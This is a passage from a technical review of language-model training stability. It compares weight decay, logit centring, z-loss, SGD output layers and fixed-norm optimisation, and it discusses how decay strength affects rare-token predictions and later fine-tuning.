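| 221 million | 0.412 | 0.253 | 0.109 | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.061 |

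Weight decay helped at every size but was usually the weakest remedy. Much of this may be due to the decay strength, since the experiment tested only one and a stronger one might have done better. At the highest learning rate, an Adam step of 0.3 balances a decay of one part in 10,000 only when the weight reaches 3,000, so this decay could do little against a steady drift. Centring removes only what the rows share, but decay also shrinks the differences between them, which the model needs for its predictions.

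Small differences in the table mean little, because whether a run diverges depends partly on chance. Stollenwerk and colleagues rank centring, the penalty on μ and soft-capping about equal, followed by z-loss and then weight decay.

Using SGD with momentum for the output layer only also prevents the drift, because it keeps the sum of the rows constant. In the 28-million-parameter runs of Chen and colleagues, this method, centring and z-loss each prevented failure with bf16 calculations and kept the rounding error small. In models with 404 million parameters, the SGD version remained stable even when the other layers had a learning rate of 0.3. Every AdamW version diverged at that rate, including those with centring or z-loss, so removing the common shift may not be enough at extreme learning rates.

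SGD needed a momentum of 0.99 to reach a competitive loss. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is why Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, who used 0.9, found SGD slightly worse than Coupled Adam. Computing the output layer in fp32 also works, but it is slower and doubles the memory the logits use.

### What z-loss leaves uncontrolled

The gradient of z-loss with respect to logit j is

2 × 0.0001 × log Z × q_j

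where q_j is the probability of class j. A very unlikely token gets almost none of this gradient, so z-loss doesn't stop a single logit from becoming extremely negative. Nor does it centre the logits. With 50,000 tokens of equal probability, log Z is zero only when every logit is −10.8. In the experiments of Stollenwerk and colleagues, the mean logit under z-loss did settle at negative values.

Kim (2026), in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, points out that the size of the penalty does not determine how much the weights change. If log Z is 10, the penalty is 0.01. The gradient's length is about 0.002 if one token has nearly all the probability, but only 0.00002 if 10,000 tokens share it equally. If log Z is −10, the penalty is the same but the gradient points the opposite way.

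The z-loss gradient that reaches the hidden layers is proportional to the average row of the output matrix, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If all the rows share a large common part, that part remains in the average, so the gradient can be large even when log Z is close to its target. In a model that uses the same matrix for its input embeddings, z-loss changes those as well.

Kim therefore tests versions that centre the logits before applying the penalty. If there are ten classes and the correct logit is 10 above the others, ordinary z-loss can fall to zero without changing this gap, because all the logits can shift together. Centring makes the correct logit 9 and the others −1, which fixes log Z at 9.0 for this gap, compared with 2.3 when all ten classes are equally likely. The centred penalty also discourages large gaps, so it limits confidence as well as drift.

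Kim tried several modified penalties on language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Weak penalties reduced the largest gradients, and the models predicted text about as well as before. Some strong penalties made updates smaller but predictions worse, and no version was best in every case.

### Training with weights of fixed norm

An optimiser can rescale each weight matrix to its original norm after every step, instead of balancing growth against decay. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) studies this method with a version of Muon for the hidden matrices and a version of AdamW for the output matrix.

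Weight decay has almost no effect in this setting because the rescaling undoes it. If a step first shrinks the weights by a factor of 1 − ηλ, restoring the norm afterwards gives the same result as a step without decay and a learning rate of η/(1 − ηλ). With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, this learning rate is only 0.1% higher than η.

A fixed norm also limits the logits, provided the activations stay bounded. Suppose the output rows have a root-mean-square length of 1 and h has a length of 32. The mean logit must then lie between -32 and 32. Individual logits can be much larger, because one row could in principle take up the whole norm of the matrix. With 50,000 tokens, that row could produce a logit of about 7,200. Learned gains can also make h longer, since the method does not fix their size.

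In a model with 208 million parameters trained on 10.4 billion tokens, fixed norms gave a loss of 2.475. Ordinary Muon reached 2.479 with the best of 25 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and 2.500 with decay four times too strong. Fixed norms improved on the best Muon loss only slightly, so their main benefit at this size is having one less setting to tune.

At the largest scale, a Muon baseline would have needed 1.58 times as much computation to match the full method. The full method combines fixed norms with rules for adjusting the learning rate to model size and the amount of data. Fixed norms without those rules were 0.70 times as efficient as the baseline, so the 1.58 figure does not measure the benefit of fixed norms alone.

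The stability measurements tracked the softmaxes inside the models, in the attention layers and in the routers that choose which parts of the network process each token. These measurements stayed bounded as the models grew, but they are not direct evidence about the output logits. Chen and colleagues mention that Marin, an open project to train language models, combines fixed norms with z-loss and found that removing z-loss made its models substantially worse. Fixed norms may therefore not be a substitute for z-loss in practice.

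### Rare tokens and later fine-tuning

Decay strength affects more than stability. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) trained language models of 270 million to 3 billion parameters and found that stronger decay hurt predictions of rare tokens more than those of common ones. This harm can be missed in the average loss, because common tokens make up most of the text.

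A small calculation shows how such a difference can arise. Suppose two tokens each have one weight that sets the logit gap in the contexts where they are correct. One accounts for a share f = 10% of the training examples and the other for 0.1%. With an L2 penalty, each weight settles where

λw = f/(1 + e^w)

With λ = 0.0001, the loss is 0.005 when the common token is correct and 0.18 when the rare one is. With λ = 0.001, the losses are 0.03 and 0.51. The same penalty applies to both weights, but the rare token's examples counteract it less often. Adam partly offsets this by taking larger steps for rare tokens, so the calculation does not predict the size of the effect in a real model.

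Stronger decay can also make a model easier to train further. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with different decay strengths and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. The table compares the strength that gave the best pretraining loss with the one that gave the best accuracy after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks. The usual default is λ = 0.1.

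| Model | Pretraining tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The models trained for longest show the trade-off most clearly. Their pretraining loss was 2.609 with λ = 0.1, 2.621 with λ = 0.3 and 2.706 with λ = 1.0. After fine-tuning, the models with λ = 0.3 and λ = 1.0 did noticeably better than the one with λ = 0.1. Decay with λ = 10 was too strong and made pretraining much worse.

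Stronger decay also raises the effective step size in hidden layers, so a higher learning rate might have brought the same benefit. Han and colleagues also varied the learning rate, and models with stronger decay still did better after fine-tuning. A poorly chosen learning rate is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

They found three other differences that might explain the benefit. With stronger decay, simple linear classifiers could more accurately read the topic or sentiment of a text from the model's activations, and the gap between training and validation loss was smaller. The product of the query and key matrices, which determines which tokens an attention head attends to, also had a lower rank, as expected from the earlier result about products of matrices. At λ = 1.0 the rank was about half as high, but at the default of 0.1 it was nearly full.

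These are correlations, and Han and colleagues did not test whether any of the three causes the better fine-tuning. Their pretraining losses are averages over all tokens, so they don't measure how much the stronger decay raised the loss on rare ones. The researchers also caution that for much larger models, or models trained for much longer, a lower pretraining loss may matter more than easier fine-tuning.
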